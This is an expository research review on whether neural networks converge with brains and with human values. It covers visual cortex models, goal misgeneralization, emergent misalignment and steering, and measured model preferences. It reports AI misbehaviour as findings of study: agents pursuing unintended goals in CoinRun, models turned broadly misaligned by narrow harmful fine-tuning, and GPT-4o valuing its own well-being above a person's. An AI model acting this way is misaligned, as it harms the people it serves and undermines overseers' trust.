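More training data does not always make a network a better model of the visual cortex. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) compared networks with the same architecture trained on about 1 million ImageNet pictures, 1.8 million pictures of places, 400 million captioned pictures or 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The networks trained on ImageNet best predicted the responses of neurons in area V4 of three macaques.

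Ren and Bashivan compared the predictions of 38 models with neurons' responses to objects on natural backgrounds and to abstract synthetic patterns, which are a harder test. They fitted each mapping from model to neurons on the natural pictures only. Typical correlations with the neurons ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models on natural pictures, but only from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones. Models with nearly equal scores for a neuron often made quite different predictions for individual pictures, so even high scores don't show that two models describe the neuron in the same way.

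Ren and Bashivan also compared what they call learning algorithms. These were different objectives, such as learning with or without labels, not different ways of updating the weights. Training with one label-free objective matched the neurons' responses to synthetic patterns much better than ordinary training with labels did, but it was no better on natural pictures.

Yet with simple shapes, networks trained on more data were more human-like. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) compared networks with data that Sablé-Meyer and colleagues had collected on how easily people spot a different shape among quadrilaterals, a measure of how distinct two shapes look to them. The distances between shapes in the best networks correlated with the human data at nearly 0.9, compared with 0.68 for a model that lists properties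 such as right angles and parallel sides. Every network trained on LAION-2B, the largest dataset tested, matched the human data better than that model did, while every network trained on the smallest version of ImageNet matched it less well.

Pajot and colleagues then tried to predict each network's agreement with people from how it was built and trained. Randomly shuffling the dataset sizes among the networks reduced the explained share of variance by 0.84. Shuffling the architectures reduced it by 0.23, the training methods by 0.05 and the numbers of weights by 0.03. But larger datasets also differ in content, and a huge collection of web pictures probably includes far more diagrams and logos than ImageNet does. The networks were still worse than people at matching photographs with abstract geometric drawings of the same things.

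More data therefore helps on some tests and not on others, and its benefits may have a limit. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf examined more than 600 models and eight collections of neural data, and found that similarity to the brain improves with pretraining data and computation but eventually levels off.

Training on more realistic images hasn't reliably brought networks closer to human judgments or brain responses either. The designers of the EcoSet image collection hoped it would produce more human-like perception than ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on EcoSet agreed less with people's judgments than those trained on ImageNet, and their 2025 study again found that EcoSet networks had severe difficulty matching human judgments. Konkle and Alvarez found that a network trained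 on video from cameras worn by babies predicted brain responses to everyday objects no better than the other networks did.

### The few dimensions that networks and brains share

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for what brain-like networks have in common. They broke each network layer's activity into principal components, which gave more than 200,000 dimensions in total. For each dimension, they measured how well other networks' activity could predict it (its "universality") and how well brain scans of eight people could.

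They did this separately for 20 networks that differed only in random seed, 19 with different architectures and nine trained on different tasks. Most dimensions were specific to one network and had no counterpart in the brain scans. The more universal a dimension was, the better the scans predicted it, with correlations of 0.61, 0.65 and 0.68 in the three groups. Very few dimensions were both present in the brain and specific to networks with a particular architecture or task.

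Universal dimensions also tend to account for much of a network's variance. Lampinen and colleagues showed that high-variance dimensions can dominate a comparison without being more important to the task. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each dimension's rank in variance, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40, so variance explains only part of the relationship.

They then kept only each network's ten most universal dimensions, or even just the top five. The networks' RSA similarity to the visual cortex hardly fell, and on average it rose slightly. A high RSA score can therefore depend on fewer than ten dimensions and provide almost no information about the thousands of others.

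The shared dimensions reflect more than the architecture or simple properties of the pictures. Untrained networks also had dimensions in common, but these resembled the brain much less and mostly reflected features such as broad patterns of light and dark. In the late layers of trained networks, the most universal dimensions grouped pictures by meaning, into people, animals, food and sports. Mahner and colleagues later found the same kind of grouping in a survey of 162 models.

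Most of Chen and Bonner's networks were trained on similar images. In a preliminary test, networks trained separately on objects, complex scenes, faces or places still shared some dimensions, and these were again the most brain-like. But whether a dimension is universal depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that if every network learned to count red pixels, that useless feature would be universal too. Their networks all came from conventional computer vision.

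### Two explanations, and how to separate them

One explanation is that networks represent the world as people do to the extent that their training data match what people see. In support of this, networks trained on everyday photographs resemble people more than those trained on satellite images, and networks trained only on faces do poorly. Other results count against it. EcoSet and the baby videos gave poor results although they are closer to what people see, and ImageNet gave good results although some 90 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds, which make up far less of what people see.

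The other explanation is that any competent learner that sees varied natural images arrives at much the same representation. This fits the small differences between collections of ordinary photographs and the dimensions that Chen and Bonner found across architectures and tasks. Raugel and colleagues also found that seven other vision models had more similar brain scores after training than before. But this explanation doesn't account for the remaining gaps. Konkle and Alvarez's networks explained only about a third of the explainable differences between everyday objects in the most advanced region they studied, and most competent networks in the 2025 odd-one-out study did badly on broad categories.

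Only the second explanation implies that the learning rule matters little. Everyday photographs might produce brain-like representations under gradient descent and different ones under another rule. The dimensions that brains and networks share are evidence against this possibility only if the brain doesn't approximate backpropagation.

*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* proposes varying the training images while keeping the architecture and objective constant. Separating the effect of the data from that of the learning rule would require varying the rule too. Researchers could train one architecture on equally large sets of everyday photographs, satellite images and cell images, using both backpropagation and a rule that makes very different updates. They would need several random seeds for each combination, and networks that perform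 about equally well. They would also have to record people's brain responses to both satellite images and everyday photographs.

If everyday experience causes the resemblance, networks trained on everyday photographs should match the brain best under both learning rules, even when people look at satellite images. If those networks match best only because the test pictures are familiar, networks trained on satellite images should match best when people look at satellite images. If any competent learner finds the same representation, neither the training pictures nor the learning rule should matter much, so a larger difference between rules than between random seeds would count against that explanation. The main obstacle is finding a very different rule that trains a network well enough.

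None of these outcomes would be evidence about motivation. DINOv3 predicted some activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in making decisions, but the people in the scanner were only looking at photographs and reporting whether they had seen them before. The match shows that the prefrontal cortex carries some of the same information about a picture as the network does. It doesn't show what the viewers wanted, and DINOv3 had no choices to make.

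## Whether shared concepts bring shared goals

The comparisons so far concern what networks represent. Viteri argues that values are built from concepts, which suggests that networks that converge on the same concepts will also converge on the same values.

Two simple agents show the gap in this inference. Both encode outcomes with the same two features, so outcome A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.5, 0.5). Each agent scores an outcome by multiplying the features by its own weights and adding the results. The table also includes a third agent and a fourth outcome, which are discussed later.

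| Outcome | Features | Agent 1, weights (1, −1) | Agent 2, weights (−1, 1) | Agent 3, weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Agents 1 and 2 have identical representations, but Agent 1 ranks the first three outcomes A, C, B, while Agent 2 ranks them B, C, A. Similarly, two chess players can understand the board equally well and want opposite results.

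### Pointing a system at a concept it already has

Shared concepts may still make shared goals easier to produce. Agent 2 already has the two features, so changing two numbers turns it into Agent 1, whereas an agent without those features would have to learn them first.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, develops this idea in *Alignment By Default* using the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different learners will form the same concepts because the world makes certain summaries useful for prediction. A system that predicts human behavior well would need some concept of what people care about. If human values, or something close to them, are a natural abstraction, the system will represent them before anyone tries to align it. Further training then only has to make that concept the system's goal. Wentworth put the chance that current methods produce aligned AI in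 this way at about 10 percent, but thought this route might still be more likely to work than many more elaborate proposals. He has been more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values as a whole are.

*Convergence of abstractions* describes the last step as building a fairly simple optimizer that "points" to a larger model's representation of human values. It says this is far from a sufficient plan for safety.

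Training a model to pursue a particular goal might take little training if the model can already represent that goal. Suppose it can represent 1,024 possible goals, and each well-chosen example of good conduct rules out half of those that remain. Ten examples would then single out one goal, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The objection is that a model can have a concept without adopting it as a goal. A model that understands human values also understands what people say they value, what a rater will approve of, and what a cruel person wants. If a rater's approval agrees with people's real interests in every training example, more examples like these won't distinguish the two. In the table, Agents 1 and 3 both rank the first three outcomes in the order A, C, B, so comparisons among those outcomes can't tell the agents apart. They differ on D, which Agent 3 ranks first and Agent 1 ranks below A. A model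 that is easy to direct toward a concept is also easy to direct away from it, since turning Agent 1 into Agent 2 takes the same two changes in reverse.

### Competence that carries over to the wrong goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. In the classic experiments on this problem, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on simple video games, then changed the games and watched what the agents did (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

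In CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It kept its skills in the new levels but pursued an unintended goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. In another game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, though half were useless.

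The CoinRun agent had two trained parts, a policy that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The researchers changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the policy kept moving the agent through the wall in all 114 cases. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same games and the same reward.

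Changing the data largely solved the problem. The agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Langosco and colleagues argued that without levels that separate the two goals, which goal the agent learns depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. They did not test how much of that bias comes from the learning rule.

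Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs that included colors and shapes it had never seen. They fitted a single score to each object, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs left out of the fit. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, even though their training did not specify how to choose between two objects.

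These preferences depended on the agent's training history. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable and the second goal's new feature gained less value. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red diamond would tend to value redness more, and the diamond shape less, than if redness had been new in the second stage. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably.

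Agents preferred different features in the two studies. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than color. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Both teams used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, so the difference probably comes from the drawings, the networks or other details of the setup.

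Changing the objective can also reduce goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training for the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. Suppose that one level in 1,000 has the coin away from the wall. An agent that ignores the coin in that level loses little average reward but has a large regret there. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist after approximate training for average reward, but not after approximate training for worst-case regret. In its experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the best policy. These methods also choose which levels the agent trains on, so they change the data as well as the objective.

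### One internal direction, opposite conduct

Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in such models' activity associated with misaligned answers. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. Adding activity along such a direction made misaligned answers more common, and removing it made them less common. A direction from one fine-tuned model also had these effects in others.

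Whether models behave well or badly can therefore depend on how much of their activity lies along a direction they share. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model with the original model's direction for honesty. One steering method raised the honesty score to 79.4 percent and the other to 74.6, both above the original model's score. The fine-tuned model still represented honesty in much the same way as the original, although it had become less honest.

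Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked each copy's heads by how strongly the heads pushed activity toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five in all three copies. Replacing the output of a copy's top five heads with the original model's output lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9 to 22.9 percent for medical advice, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent for finance and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had far less effect. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

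The shared direction is less general than it first seemed. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code. Rewriting the medical advice as code lowered its similarity to the original to 0.46. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent instead of lowering it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise reports limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, and traces one apparent effect, very rapid recovery, to differences in the length of the training answers.

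In each of these comparisons, the fine-tuned models also started from the same trained network and may have inherited the shared direction from it. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that independently trained models would converge on a shared direction. The comparisons are better evidence that further training can reverse a model's behavior while leaving much of its representation in place.

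### Preferences that become more alike

The most direct evidence for shared values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, an outcome *x* has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and

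probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

Preferences were more coherent in larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, appeared in less than 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models. A linear readout could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and did so better in larger models. As models became more capable, their utilities also became more similar.

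Similar models don't necessarily have human values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Few people would endorse either preference.

### Shared text, shared post-training or convergence as such

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining text makes the models' preferences alike, but they did not test this. Companies also post-train their models in similar ways, which could have the same effect. A third possibility is that capable systems tend toward the same values whatever text they are trained on.

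Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that biases from pretraining persist in reward models, which score possible answers and help guide post-training. One developer had built two reward models with the same preference data, starting from different language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama to "Freedom". Across ten reward models, those based on Llama favored words about individual achievement, while those based on Gemma favored words about relationships. The same difference appeared in the pretrained models, and it persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

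This result supports Mazeika and colleagues' focus on pretraining but limits their conclusion. The gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with model size, so larger models from the two families were less alike on this question. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the text, because Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and other parts of training.

Some similarity between models exists before post-training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that pretrained models asked to complete metaphors already converged on a small set of comparisons. Prompts written in the style of an assistant made their answers more uniform. Qwen3 needed less of this prompting than the other models, possibly because its pretraining text contained more examples of an assistant following instructions. If so, it may be impossible to cleanly separate the effects of shared text from those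 of shared post-training in such models.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behavior was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying answers in an exam, and compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The ratings differed clearly between companies, and models from the same company tended to cluster together. Kirgis notes that this is consistent with an effect of post-training, but the study can't show which stage of training is responsible. At nearly every company, more capable models were further from the American average because they gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty.

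*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite trend on a different test, in which a self-driving car must harm one group of people or another. Across 75 model configurations, a tenfold increase in size brought the models' answers about 21 percent closer to human preferences. Whether larger models come closer to human values therefore depends on which values the test measures. Models could be growing more similar to each other even under Kirgis's trend, since they could all move away from the human average in the same direction.

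None of these studies shows that capable systems converge regardless of their training data, because all the models learned from large, overlapping collections of human writing. A proper test would require training capable models on separate bodies of text that express different values.

Part of the apparent convergence could also come from measurement. Small models answer less consistently, and this noise lowers the measured similarity between models. Suppose two models' true preferences have a correlation of 0.8. If half of the variance in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be about 0.4. If only a tenth is noise, it will be 0.72. The preferences would seem to converge even though only the consistency of the answers had changed. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence and similarity rise together, which fits this explanation as well as their own.

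### Whether such choices reveal values

Several researchers doubt that forced choices measure values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from Mazeika and colleagues do not replicate when models can say they are indifferent. In their own survey experiments, trivial changes such as reversing the answer scale often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

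Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking with random noise. In dilemmas about whom a car should hit, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Such patterns were too frequent for any single ranking with independent noise to explain. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for one model to almost 5 for another, and was about 2.6 for human data. Whether two models agree on average therefore doesn't establish which of these rankings they share.

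However, it also took several rankings to explain some models' answers about which of two cities has more people. That question has a correct answer, so a mixture of rankings need not mean that a model has several sets of values. It could reflect different ways of guessing.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the measured preferences influence how a model acts. They first replicated the main result on coherence, with fitted utilities correctly predicting 94.4 percent of new choices in seven models. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

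The models did not write better for outcomes they individually preferred. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. The models could write better, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons. They also did worse when winning would fund something generally harmful.

Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that the preferences extend beyond forced choices, since the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time when answering in their own words. Those answers are still stated preferences, whereas Zhou and Ackerman measured effort on another task. Models therefore seem to be converging in what they say they prefer, but it is much less certain that they are converging in what they will work for.

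### The brain's reward function

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes argues that human motives originate outside the part of the brain that learns most concepts. He divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world during life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved circuits that produce rewards and other signals in response to things like pain, food and company. Through learning, a person comes to want whatever leads to reward.

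On this view, an AI system could learn much as the cortex does and still have very different goals, because its engineers gave it a different reward function. It might understand friendship as well as people do without caring about it. In the table, this means keeping the features and changing the weights. Better understanding would not correct the difference. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model can make things worse, because the agent will pursue the wrong goal more competently.

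However, the reward function doesn't determine everything. People with similar innate drives grow up to hold opposing political and moral views, so experience must matter too. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward for reaching the coin was correct. Byrnes's argument applies most directly to systems that learn mainly from rewards. A language model may acquire some human motives without having a human reward function, by imitating people whose motives came from one.

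Byrnes's argument supports the skeptical view about values only if that view counts the objective as well as the data. It is evidence against explanations based on data alone, and against Noosphere89's guess that data shape most of human values, unless data includes rewards. It also does not show that the learning rule is unimportant, because it compares systems that learn in similar ways but have different rewards. When the data and reward fit more than one goal, as they did in CoinRun, the learning rule could still help determine which goal an agent acquires.

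## Observations of language models: values learned from human text

A language model has no body and no innate drives, so any human values it acquires must come from what people wrote and from the training that companies add afterward.

### How predicting text can carry values

Suppose a story in the training text reads "She kept the money from the wallet. That night she felt", and 80 percent of writers would continue with "guilty" and 20 percent with "lucky". A model that gives each word a probability of 50 percent has an average loss of 0.69, while one that gives them 80 and 20 percent has an average loss of 0.50. Lowering the loss therefore pushes a model to represent what people tend to regret, although nobody labeled the story with a moral judgment.

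To predict longer texts well, a language model has to represent more of what people want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story that a pretrained model helped to write. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. David has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Continuing such a story well requires some representation of what both characters want.

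A pretrained model can continue text by a saint or a swindler, so it has no single set of values. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose that post-training selects one of the characters the model can already imitate and refines it into "the Assistant", the character that users talk to. Each training answer is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the model starts with even odds between a careful character and a careless one. The careful one would give a certain kind of answer 80 percent of the time, and the careless one 20 percent. One such answer moves the odds to 4 to 1 in favor of the careful character, and three move them to 64 to 1. The model will then imitate the careful character even in situations that the three answers did not cover.

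Some evidence supports this account. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o in which the internal feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another study they cite found that an internal direction for assistant-like characters existed before post-training. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human character would. Anthropic's *persona selection model* post adds that human-like behavior seems to be the default in training, and that the company wouldn't know how to avoid it.

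Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. The network might have goals that don't belong to any character, and current tools may be better at finding features that survive from pretraining than features that post-training creates.

If the account is right, it favors the skeptical view, since any learning rule that predicted text well enough would give a model much the same characters. It is less clear whether the selection step also favors that view. In the example with the odds, the model treats a careful answer as a sign of a careful character, but it could instead have learned a narrow habit for that kind of question. Both fit the training answers, so the learning rule could affect which one the model learns.

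### Word associations and a moral direction

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) credits Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) with showing that word vectors pick up human attitudes from text. Word vectors are lists of numbers fitted so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. According to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), the 2017 study used vectors from a collection of 840 billion words.

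Their test imitates the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. For each word, it compares

average cosine similarity to pleasant words − average cosine similarity to unpleasant words.

*Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) uses the contrast between pleasant flowers and unpleasant insects to explain a test for bias in word vectors. The test subtracts a word's average similarity to unpleasant words from its average similarity to pleasant words. If "rose" averages 0.5 with pleasant words and 0.2 with unpleasant words, it scores 0.3. If "caterpillar" averages 0.2 and 0.3, it scores −0.1. Word vectors consistently reproduced biases that psychologists had measured in people, including stereotypes.

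The word vectors came from the GloVe method, which fits them to counts of how often words occur near each other. The method has no hidden layers, so even a very simple learner can pick up these associations. But an association with "pleasant" is not yet a preference, because a word vector does not make choices.

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for something closer to a moral judgment. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?", fed these to a version of BERT adapted for comparing sentences, and took the first principal component of its activity, which they called the moral direction. A phrase's position along it gives a score from −1 (don't) to 1 (do). They then asked 29 students and 234 online participants the same kind of yes-or-no question and put the answers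 on the same scale.

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and at 0.79 with the online participants'. The direction also identified the more acceptable of two statements in 84 percent of 966 pairs, without any training on that task. But the direction depended on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues started from verbs that earlier work had ranked as clearly good, clearly bad or in between, and randomly chosen verbs gave a moderate correlation at best. They also cautioned that BERT's scores reflect the people who wrote its training text, which was mostly English books and Wikipedia.

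*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews later studies that found that simple linear readouts can recover moral categories from the middle layers of larger models. It also describes models whose concrete judgments contradict their abstract principles, and models that adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

### Knowing, answering and acting

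It helps to ask separately whether a language model knows what people value, whether its answers match theirs, and whether it acts on those values. A swindler, for example, may know what honesty requires and give honest-sounding answers in an interview, but still cheat. For language models, the evidence is strongest that they know what people value.

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors with 15 settings to make 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They asked models to predict the average appropriateness ratings given by 555 Americans, who had each rated 50 situations from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any participant did. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7 percent of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4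 than 96.0 percent.

The comparison somewhat favors the models, because participants gave their own ratings rather than guessing the average. The models also made some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but people rated it 6.43, perhaps because they were thinking of hymn books. Models from different companies tended to err in the same direction, which could be because they trained on similar text or learned from it in similar ways.

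Current models' answers match people's well in simple cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave people and models 500 short moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88.3 to 88.9 percent of them. The annotators agreed with one another 88.1 percent of the time, but matching one person is harder than matching a majority, because a single person's answer is noisier.

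The models and annotators differed more in their reasons than in their answers. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and gets the reply, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the item's three annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong. In questions about duties, annotators most often judged an excuse "irrelevant" (38 percent), while the three leading models most often judged it "morally wrong" (57 percent). Annotators also cited promise-keeping far more often than the models did. When choosing principles for everyday wrongs, the leading models overlapped more with one another (0.69) than the annotators did among themselves (0.42) or with models (0.35). There were only five annotators, all with a similar Central European background, and a model's stated reason need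 not be what produced its answer. Still, two systems that agree on familiar cases for different reasons may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Models also match people's moral judgments less closely when people disagree among themselves. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 personal dilemmas from a large online forum where users judge each other's conduct. For each dilemma, it compared the share of people who found the conduct acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. The shares were close when nearly all the people agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap for GPT models averaged about 34 percentage points, often because a model kept giving the same verdict. Models also appealed to fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all their mentions of values, compared with 35.2 percent for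 people's ten most common. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding emotional content to a scenario reversed up to 20 percent of language models' yes-or-no moral verdicts, with smaller effects in more capable models.

Evidence that models act on the values they express is weaker. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares the values that models state with the actions they pick in described situations. The rate of agreement was mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.653. Those models are old, and picking an action from a description is still answering a question rather than acting. But Zhou and Ackerman found more recently that models did not write better entries when winning would fund an outcome they preferred,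 which also suggests a gap between what models express and what they do.

### Whose values

The term "human values" is too broad for what these models express. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked early models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. According to the summary in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), models trained on human feedback leaned toward the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes. One of them expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, so it no longer reflected the variety of opinion even within the groups it resembled.

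Comparisons between countries show a similar skew. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which five GPT models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers similar to those of Catholic European countries, and their answers varied much less than people's do. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examines the advice three leading models gave on ten personal dilemmas, set in ten countries. The advice was generally more individualist than the countries' survey answers, with the largest gap for Nigeria. For Japan it was less individualist, apparently because the models relied on an old stereotype. Claude and GPT-5.4 had almost exactly the same average bias,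 although different companies built them.

If training text determines values, models trained on less Western text should express less Western values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) finds no sign of this. Three Chinese-developed Qwen models, trained heavily on Chinese text, still fell on the Western side of the cultural map, and AceGPT, a model adapted to Arabic, did not move toward Arab values. Both kinds of model also learned from a lot of English text, which weakens this apparent evidence against the view that data decide everything. The paper attributes these results more to the test than to the training data, because the map is based on ten questions asked in English.

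Khan and colleagues give further reasons to distrust such tests. When they let GPT-4o answer "no preference" in comparisons of lives from different countries, it did so every time. This doesn't prove that it is impartial, because it could have learned to give that answer whatever it would do under pressure. They also had models choose between job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. The models favored different values when they were asked for reasons before the rating. When the researchers prompted models to answer as people from particular countries, the models' answers differed from real people's about two to six times as much as the answers of people from different countries differed from each other.

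These problems affect fine comparisons more than coarse ones. If a test's results change with its wording, they can't show that a model's values fall between those of France and Italy, but wording is unlikely to explain why models rate killing people as worse than killing time.

### Differences between companies' models

Surveys measure models' opinions, but people mostly use models for help. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,307 values that Claude models expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of these values to generate more than 300,000 requests where a model can't fully satisfy both values. In one, a user asks for a thrilling story about 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson, so creative freedom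 conflicts with moral instruction.

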